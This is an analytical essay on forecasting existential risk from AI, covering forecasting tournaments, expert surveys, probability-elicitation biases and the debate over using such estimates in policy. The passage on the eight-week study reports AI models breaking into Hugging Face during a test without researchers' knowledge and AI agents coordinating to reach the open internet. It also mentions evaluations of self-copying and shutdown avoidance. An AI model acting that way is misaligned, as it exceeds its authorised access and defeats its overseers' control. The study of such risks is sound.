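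The wording of a question affects experts' forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey that asked AI researchers about future developments in two logically equivalent ways. Some questions asked for the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened. Others asked for its chance of happening within 10, 25 or 50 years. The two versions gave different results for every prediction, and the paper averages them. Because the questions concerned the timing of events rather than tiny probabilities, the results don't show how much wording would change experts' estimates of extinction risk.

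Skilled forecasters also use extremely small numbers loosely. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament, found that 13 of 161 predictions were no higher than about 1 in 8 trillion. A few were exactly zero, mostly from superforecasters, who presumably meant that the risk was negligible. Some people use high numbers loosely too. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about the risk of human extinction from AI and put it at "maybe like 15%".

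### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass, from the early "free-for-all" to the "endgame" at the party convention, and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses this as its main example of how a list of steps can make almost anything look improbable. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination.

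Trump's victory doesn't show that the 2% estimate was wrong, because things with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The 25% estimate is stronger evidence of a mistake, because a candidate who has won four difficult stages is probably stronger than he first seemed. Arbital suggests that people don't revise their estimates enough when they only imagine those wins.

Suppose Silver had been 90% confident that Trump was a weak candidate, with a 40% chance of winning each of six stages, and 10% confident that he was a strong one, with a 90% chance at each. As with Aida's and Bjorn's estimates of AI risk, using the first-stage average of 45% at every stage makes the overall probability too low, 0.8% instead of 5.7%. After four wins, Trump would have a 74% chance of being a strong candidate and a 64% chance of winning the last two stages.

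The Arbital article also says that some of the stages may be unnecessary. Trump, for example, won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a fight at the convention. Another alleged fault is that people prefer to give each stage a moderate probability, so every extra stage lowers the total, and a motivated sceptic can keep adding stages. The article quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls the whole approach "a doomed methodology".

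The fault-tree experiments are good evidence for the point about unnecessary stages. If people don't notice that three branches are missing from a diagram of what can go wrong with a car, they will probably also miss other routes to a nomination or a catastrophe.

The claim about moderate probabilities has some support, since people overestimate rare causes of death, underestimate common ones and drift towards giving each option an equal share, which is 50% when the options are yes and no. But this drift makes a multi-step estimate too low only if the steps are likely. Suppose someone moves every probability a fifth of the way towards 50%. If six steps each have a 95% chance, the answer should be 74%, but this person estimates 86% for each step and gets 40%. If the six steps each have a 5% chance, the answer should be 1 in 64 million, but the person estimates 14% for each step and gets 1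 in 133,000, which is almost 500 times too high.

None of these experiments tests whether people update too little on imagined successes. The correlations among Carlsmith's reviewers fit that explanation but come from very few people. Psychologists have documented an error in the opposite direction, the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts. Breaking a story into steps and multiplying their probabilities helps correct that error, so people who stop using the method may make estimates that are too high.

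Adding up many routes to an outcome can mislead in the same way as multiplying many steps. Someone who never gives a step more than 99% will give a 100-step plan at most a 37% chance of success, even if every step is practically certain. If they also never give a route to disaster less than 1%, they will put the chance of disaster from 100 independent routes at 63% or more, however absurd the routes are. People rarely do this second calculation explicitly. More often, they say that things could go wrong in many ways and leave the reader to imagine a large total.

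The unpacking experiments are more direct evidence for this reverse fallacy than for the original, because they studied lists of alternatives rather than sequences of steps. Listing ten ways AI could cause a disaster will probably make readers judge a disaster more likely, and listing ten ways to prevent one will probably have the opposite effect.

Little systematic evidence supports either fallacy. Silver's forecast is a single case, and Yudkowsky chose it after the result had turned out to be surprising. A fair test would collect many events with known outcomes, have some people estimate each event's probability in steps and others estimate it directly, and compare their accuracy. Until then, it is reasonable to check whether an estimate leaves out routes to the outcome or ignores links between steps, but not to dismiss it just because it has many steps.

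### Ways to check a stated credence

A simple way to check a credence is to ask for it in more than one form. Someone who says 5% could also write it as 1 in 20 and compare it with events whose odds they know. In the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American will die from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the 1 in 50,000 that Karger remembered from the data. The comparison raised her estimate and made it more accurate, but this is one person's answer to one question, and there is no data to check an answer about extinction.

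Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, note that people usually ignore very small probabilities but give them too much weight once asked about them. They planned to test whether good forecasters can judge tiny probabilities consistently, and whether they can do so accurately in simulated worlds where researchers know the answers. They also planned to ask whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. By September 2024, an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov had collected forecasts from a few hundred people. Early results suggested that some ways of asking produced more accurate answers, but Karger wasn't sure the finding would hold.

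*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), another study from the institute, compared two formats for less extreme questions. It surveyed 1,147 people repeatedly about continuous quantities. In the probability format, a forecaster might give the chance that a price will exceed $80. In the quantile format, they might give the price that has a 10% chance of being exceeded. The quantile format produced more reliable answers. Forecasters can't use it directly for a yes-or-no event like extinction, but they could use it for the number of deaths in a pandemic.

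People can also check whether their credences obey the rules of probability. Collins, Mandel and colleagues describe research in which giving more weight to people whose answers were more consistent made the group more accurate (*The Wisdom of the Coherent*). *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018) discusses adjusting the answers themselves. If an analyst gives a 30% chance that a ceasefire will hold and an 80% chance that it won't, subtracting five percentage points from each makes them add up to 100%.

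The check is less useful with only two options, because people's answers usually add up to 100% even when unpacking has biased them. Asking separately about at least three options works better. Someone who puts extinction at 5% overall, but gives 4% each to AI, pandemics and nuclear war as the cause, has found an inconsistency, since the three causes add up to 12%. Consistent answers can still be inaccurate. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance and survival a 95% chance is consistent, and so is someone who gives extinction a 1 in 15 million chance and survival the rest.

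*Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* tested whether forecasters do better if they think about the lowest and highest reasonable values before choosing a best estimate. Putting the range first made no significant difference in eight of nine tests, and the ranges themselves were no better calibrated.

Readers of the institute's plans suggested further checks that still need testing. Stan Pinsent proposed having people first choose an order of magnitude and then narrow it down, and showing them what their answers imply. For example, someone who puts the probability of extinction from all biological causes at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8% is implying that natural pandemics account for four-fifths of the biological risk, and may want to reconsider.

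Vasco Grilo pointed out that forecasters may be picturing the wrong event. The tournament's extinction questions concerned a fall in the world's population to 5,000, a loss of 99.99994% of about eight billion people. A forecaster who imagines a loss of 99.99% is imagining 800,000 survivors. Grilo suggested asking about several levels of loss between 10% and near-total extinction, so that forecasters have to say how much less likely each level is than the one before.

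## Forecasting tournaments and expert surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose questions Grilo wanted to refine, from June to October 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor reject its results as a guide to policy, but they called it the most elaborate and well-executed exercise of its kind.

The tournament had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's post on the AI results swaps those two numbers, but its own table includes answers from 88 superforecasters, so 80 is too low. Over four stages, participants first forecast alone, then discussed their answers within their own group of superforecasters or experts, and later worked in mixed teams, where they wrote out their reasons and tried to change each other's minds.

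Karger and colleagues had warned that ordinary tournaments work poorly for existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly. The institute therefore paid for accuracy on short-range questions and for persuasive arguments, and used reciprocal scoring for long-range questions.

A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000. In Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament*, Alexander doubts that anything in recorded history clearly qualifies as a catastrophe, since the Black Death killed about 20% of people but took decades. The table gives the median answers from the AI post, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the discussion below it. The AI rows cover only AI experts.

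| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% versus 2.13%), but they thought extinction from AI was about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors in remote places, but Alexander suggests that an AI system could hunt them down.

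Forecasters within each group disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. A quarter of the AI experts put extinction from AI at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the credence is the arithmetic mean, which must be at least 3.8% given the median and these quartiles. The institute also published 95% confidence intervals for the extinction medians, which look surprisingly narrow. They measure how precisely the tournament estimated the median forecast, and are very little guide to how sure anyone was of the risk.

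### Why four months of argument changed so little

Few participants changed their minds, despite the money on offer for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if people were weighing the evidence as Bayesians. They argue that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result that could embarrass them is due soon. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. This evidence covers only the most worried group, but confirmation bias could equally explain why the superforecasters didn't change their minds either.

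The format probably contributed. In an account that Alexander quotes, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, recalls that the discussion was spread too thinly over dozens of questions. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, and met many superforecasters who suspected that recent AI progress was hype. Another participant remembered waiting more than a week for replies, by which time the details had faded from memory.

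The results also depend on who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats preventing extinction as a leading priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts' medians therefore come from people who cared enough about the subject to sign up and stay, and there is no way to tell what a random sample of specialists would have said.

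The two groups agreed much more closely where there were historical records. Alexander estimates from past centuries that a natural pandemic of the kind the tournament asked about has roughly a 20% chance of happening by 2100. The experts said 8% and the superforecasters 4%, and Alexander considers both answers reasonable because medicine has improved. Their answers differed by a factor of two, compared with a factor of eight for extinction from AI. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that part of the disagreement is about how fragile the world is in general.

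The participants who did best on reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' answers, gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. The median was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts, though that group of experts had only five people. And the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom already know one another and have spent years comparing forecasts.

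### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its study of those results found almost no difference in overall accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

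Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Four of the questions concerned AI's scores on three tests and when it would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. On average, the experts had given the actual outcomes a 24.6% chance and the superforecasters 9.7%. For the Olympiad alone, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, especially the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

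The AI results are some reason to trust the experts more about AI. All four outcomes reflect the same surprise, that AI models improved faster than expected. Counting that surprise once, using the two groups' average probabilities, favours the experts by only about 2.5 to one. Multiplying the ratios of the groups' probabilities for all four outcomes would give about 65 to one, but that would be valid only if the outcomes were independent.

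Forecasters can also be right about the speed of progress but wrong about the danger. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply, or to change the economy as profoundly, would arrive by 2070. The median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. Persuading the superforecasters that such AI is coming would therefore leave most of the gap between the two groups in place.

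Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no sign that it beat extending the trend.

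The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range estimates to believe. But accuracy on the 38 short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with estimates of the long-run risks, so neither side can claim that the more accurate forecasters agree with it.

The lack of a correlation doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for long-range questions. None of those questions has an answer yet, so the study could only compare people's short-range accuracy with how high their long-range estimates were. A correlation would also have been hard to interpret. If the most accurate people had all given low estimates, that would have supported low estimates only to the extent that skill at predicting the next three years carries over to the next 80.

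A weak link between skill and risk estimates could also have gone undetected. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. If only a third of the variation in people's scores came from skill and the rest from luck, a true correlation of 0.25 would show up as about 0.14, just below that threshold. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom agrees that artificial general intelligence exists by then. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

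Waiting until 2100 would barely help show whose estimate was better. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of surviving AI until then and the experts gave it 97%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03.

Forecasts made since the tournament have missed in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while the heads of AI companies expected it to be slightly faster. This is further reason to discount superforecasters' AI timelines, though the same caveat applies about what this implies for extinction.

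### Eight weeks with 22 people

In April and May 2023 the institute tried a smaller, more intensive format. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. The worried participants were all experts, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median worried participant put in 31.

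At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the discussions. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement is unlikely to be due to simple misunderstanding.

The participants then searched for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer to one of the top questions would, on average, close about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of more than 20.

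Arithmetic explains part of this. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger recalls that the sceptics gave the evaluator's finding about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. To be consistent, they would have to lower their estimate to about 0.09% if the finding never came. They therefore saw about a 99% chance that their estimate would barely change, even though the finding would raise it tenfold.

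The sceptics had said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory, and evidence of roughly this kind has since appeared. According to a Bloomberg article reprinted by insider.gr, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the researchers' knowledge. Later reports described hundreds of AI agents coordinating to reach the open internet. After these reports, it would be worth asking the same 22 people again.

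The two sides' forecasts were much closer for the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Over the next 1,000 years, the worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, a large fall in population and very low well-being. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping events was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

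Some of that agreement comes from the broader list of outcomes. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the 1,000 years, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100, roughly 19 times their estimate for an existential catastrophe by then. They must either think most of the bad outcomes would not be existential catastrophes or expect most of the danger to come after 2100.

The institute has kept looking for more informative questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and collected 75 questions, which they rated by how much each answer would reveal about the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100.

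### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a longitudinal panel that asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public about AI at intervals to track their accuracy. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the panel's experts gave AI a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. The institute asked the question in late spring, and Bloomberg describes it as being about the death of at least 10% of the world's population.

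The same announcement launched weekly forecasts by AI models. Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short rationale (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The table compares these sources. The AI models' figures come from Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026).

| Who estimated an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% |
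| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% |
| Longitudinal panel's experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% |
| AI models, 2026 | Under 0.5% | Under 5% |

The experts on the 2026 panel gave an estimate for 2050 that was less than half the tournament experts' estimate, even though AI had progressed faster than expected in the meantime. The two groups were recruited separately, and the tournament had drawn heavily on effective altruists, so the lower estimate doesn't mean that experts have become less worried. The two groups' estimates for 2030 are almost the same, although the later panel was considering a period little more than half as long.

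The AI models also gave an 8.5% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050, about twice the 3.85% that superforecasters gave in 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that researchers don't yet know how far this success extends to other kinds. Rare catastrophes offer few past cases for either models or people to learn from. The models may also be drawing on the published human estimates, in which case their agreement with those estimates is weak confirmation.

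Harford sees an advantage in the project also covering smaller disasters, such as AI causing a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage, because those forecasts can be checked. If the models turn out to overestimate the probability of small disasters, that will be some evidence about their estimates for larger ones, though going from a thousand deaths to 800 million is a large extrapolation.

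In late 2025, MIT researchers convened a panel of 272 experts, who rated 24 kinds of AI risk anonymously over three rounds and read each other's reasons between rounds. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Five stayed above 10% even after the panel allowed for cost-effective precautions.

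That is over 30 times the longitudinal panel's 0.3%, but "catastrophe" is defined far more broadly here. The MIT panel counted any event causing a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. The two results are compatible, but each needs to be quoted with its definition. IDM also reports that the 2022 tournament put extinction from AI near 3%, which is the experts' median, and omits the superforecasters' 0.38%.

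Some people at AI companies give much higher estimates than any of these panels. Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that those least familiar with ideas from AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read them. A survey at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations, but opinions changed little in the tournament and the eight-week project, which is a reason to doubt that exposure to arguments explains most of the difference.

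### Whether governments should use these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction from AI. They see only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic: point to the frequency of similar past events, derive the number from a trusted theory, or appeal to a record of skill. They think all three fail here. Animal extinctions and past industrial revolutions don't help predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. There is no theory of AI risk comparable to the physics used to predict asteroid impacts, and a good record on elections doesn't show that someone can forecast extinction. In their written reasons, tournament participants speculated about persuasion, nanobots and resources in space without a quantitative model.

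Their case rests on legitimacy as well as accuracy. A government that restricts what people may do, for instance by forbidding companies to release AI models openly, owes those people an explanation they could reasonably accept. A forecast of 3% is a poor explanation if the forecasters can't say how they arrived at it.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and a high estimate can signal membership among people who worry about AI. This is plausible and fits the make-up of the tournament's expert group. They argue less convincingly that a forecaster with a wide range should report the high end because the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates of rare events so heavily. The score already balances that penalty against the chance of incurring it, so a forecaster expects to do best by reporting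 the mean of the range, as they acknowledge in a footnote to their essay.

Karger replies that officials who discuss these risks already rely on forecasts, usually without stating them. When Congress holds a hearing on extinction from AI, it assumes that the risk is big enough to deserve one. Published numbers at least let people say whether they are more or less worried than a known group. Central banks have similarly tracked surveys of expected inflation for decades.

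Decisions imply a probability even when nobody states one. If a government cares only about money and refuses to spend $3 billion on a measure certain to prevent a $100 billion disaster, it is acting as if the chance of that disaster were below 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI development and say these would probably increase existential risk. One reader replied that if the probabilities are too uncertain to support restrictions, they are also too uncertain to support that claim. The reader is right about the claim, but Narayanan and Kapoor could drop it and still argue that whoever wants to limit people's freedom has to justify doing so first.

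Another reader raised a problem that better forecasting wouldn't solve, which is that a risk may be low only because people are expected to act on it. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for the Earth and everyone was sure that we would deflect it, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, yet cancelling the deflection would be a terrible mistake. Estimates of the risk from AI likewise include a guess about what people will do to make it safe. A government would need to know whether a forecaster said 0.4% because they think AI is not very dangerous or because they expect governments and companies to respond to the danger in time.

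Estimates that differ widely can still settle some decisions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of faster science against the risk that it will help someone create a deadly pathogen. In its simplest example, a parent can delay that danger by pausing science for a year. Without the pause, their child and grandchild each face an extra chance *d* of dying, but the grandchild's lifetime welfare rises by about 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through better health. The risks and benefits balance when 2*d* = 0.386%, or *d* is about 0.2%. In a fuller model, they balance when *d* is 0.12%.

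The tournament's forecasts imply an extra risk of between 0.002% and 0.04% a year. Although the top of that range is 20 times the bottom, all of it is below the break-even point, so on this model science should continue whether one uses the superforecasters' forecasts or the experts'. However, only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity, and the simple calculation no longer applies if pausing science could change the chance of extinction.

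When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, even though their estimates of the probability of extinction differed eightfold. That difference would matter more in deciding whether to take a costly measure such as halting AI development.

Karger concedes part of the criticism. He thinks an official can do little with a "black box number" from strangers on the internet, and he would rather have analysts who explain what drives the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also want forecasts to come with their evidence and method, and they praise the tournament for publishing its participants' reasons.

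They reissued their essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, saying that the newer estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024. In the new introduction, they write that they don't object to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the institute's longitudinal panel and considers it extremely valuable, and both think forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can help governments.

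Harford doubts that even an accurate probability would be enough. He retells a story about planners at a maker of mainframe computers who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but never asked whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops. A government could likewise have the right probability for an AI disaster and still prepare for the wrong kind of disaster.

Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani call AI transformative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), and they take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. They expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against its dangers. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 0.38% and someone who puts it at 3% could both support spending more on resilience. The two could still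 disagree about whether resilience is enough, because that depends on the probability of a disaster that people could not survive however resilient society was.
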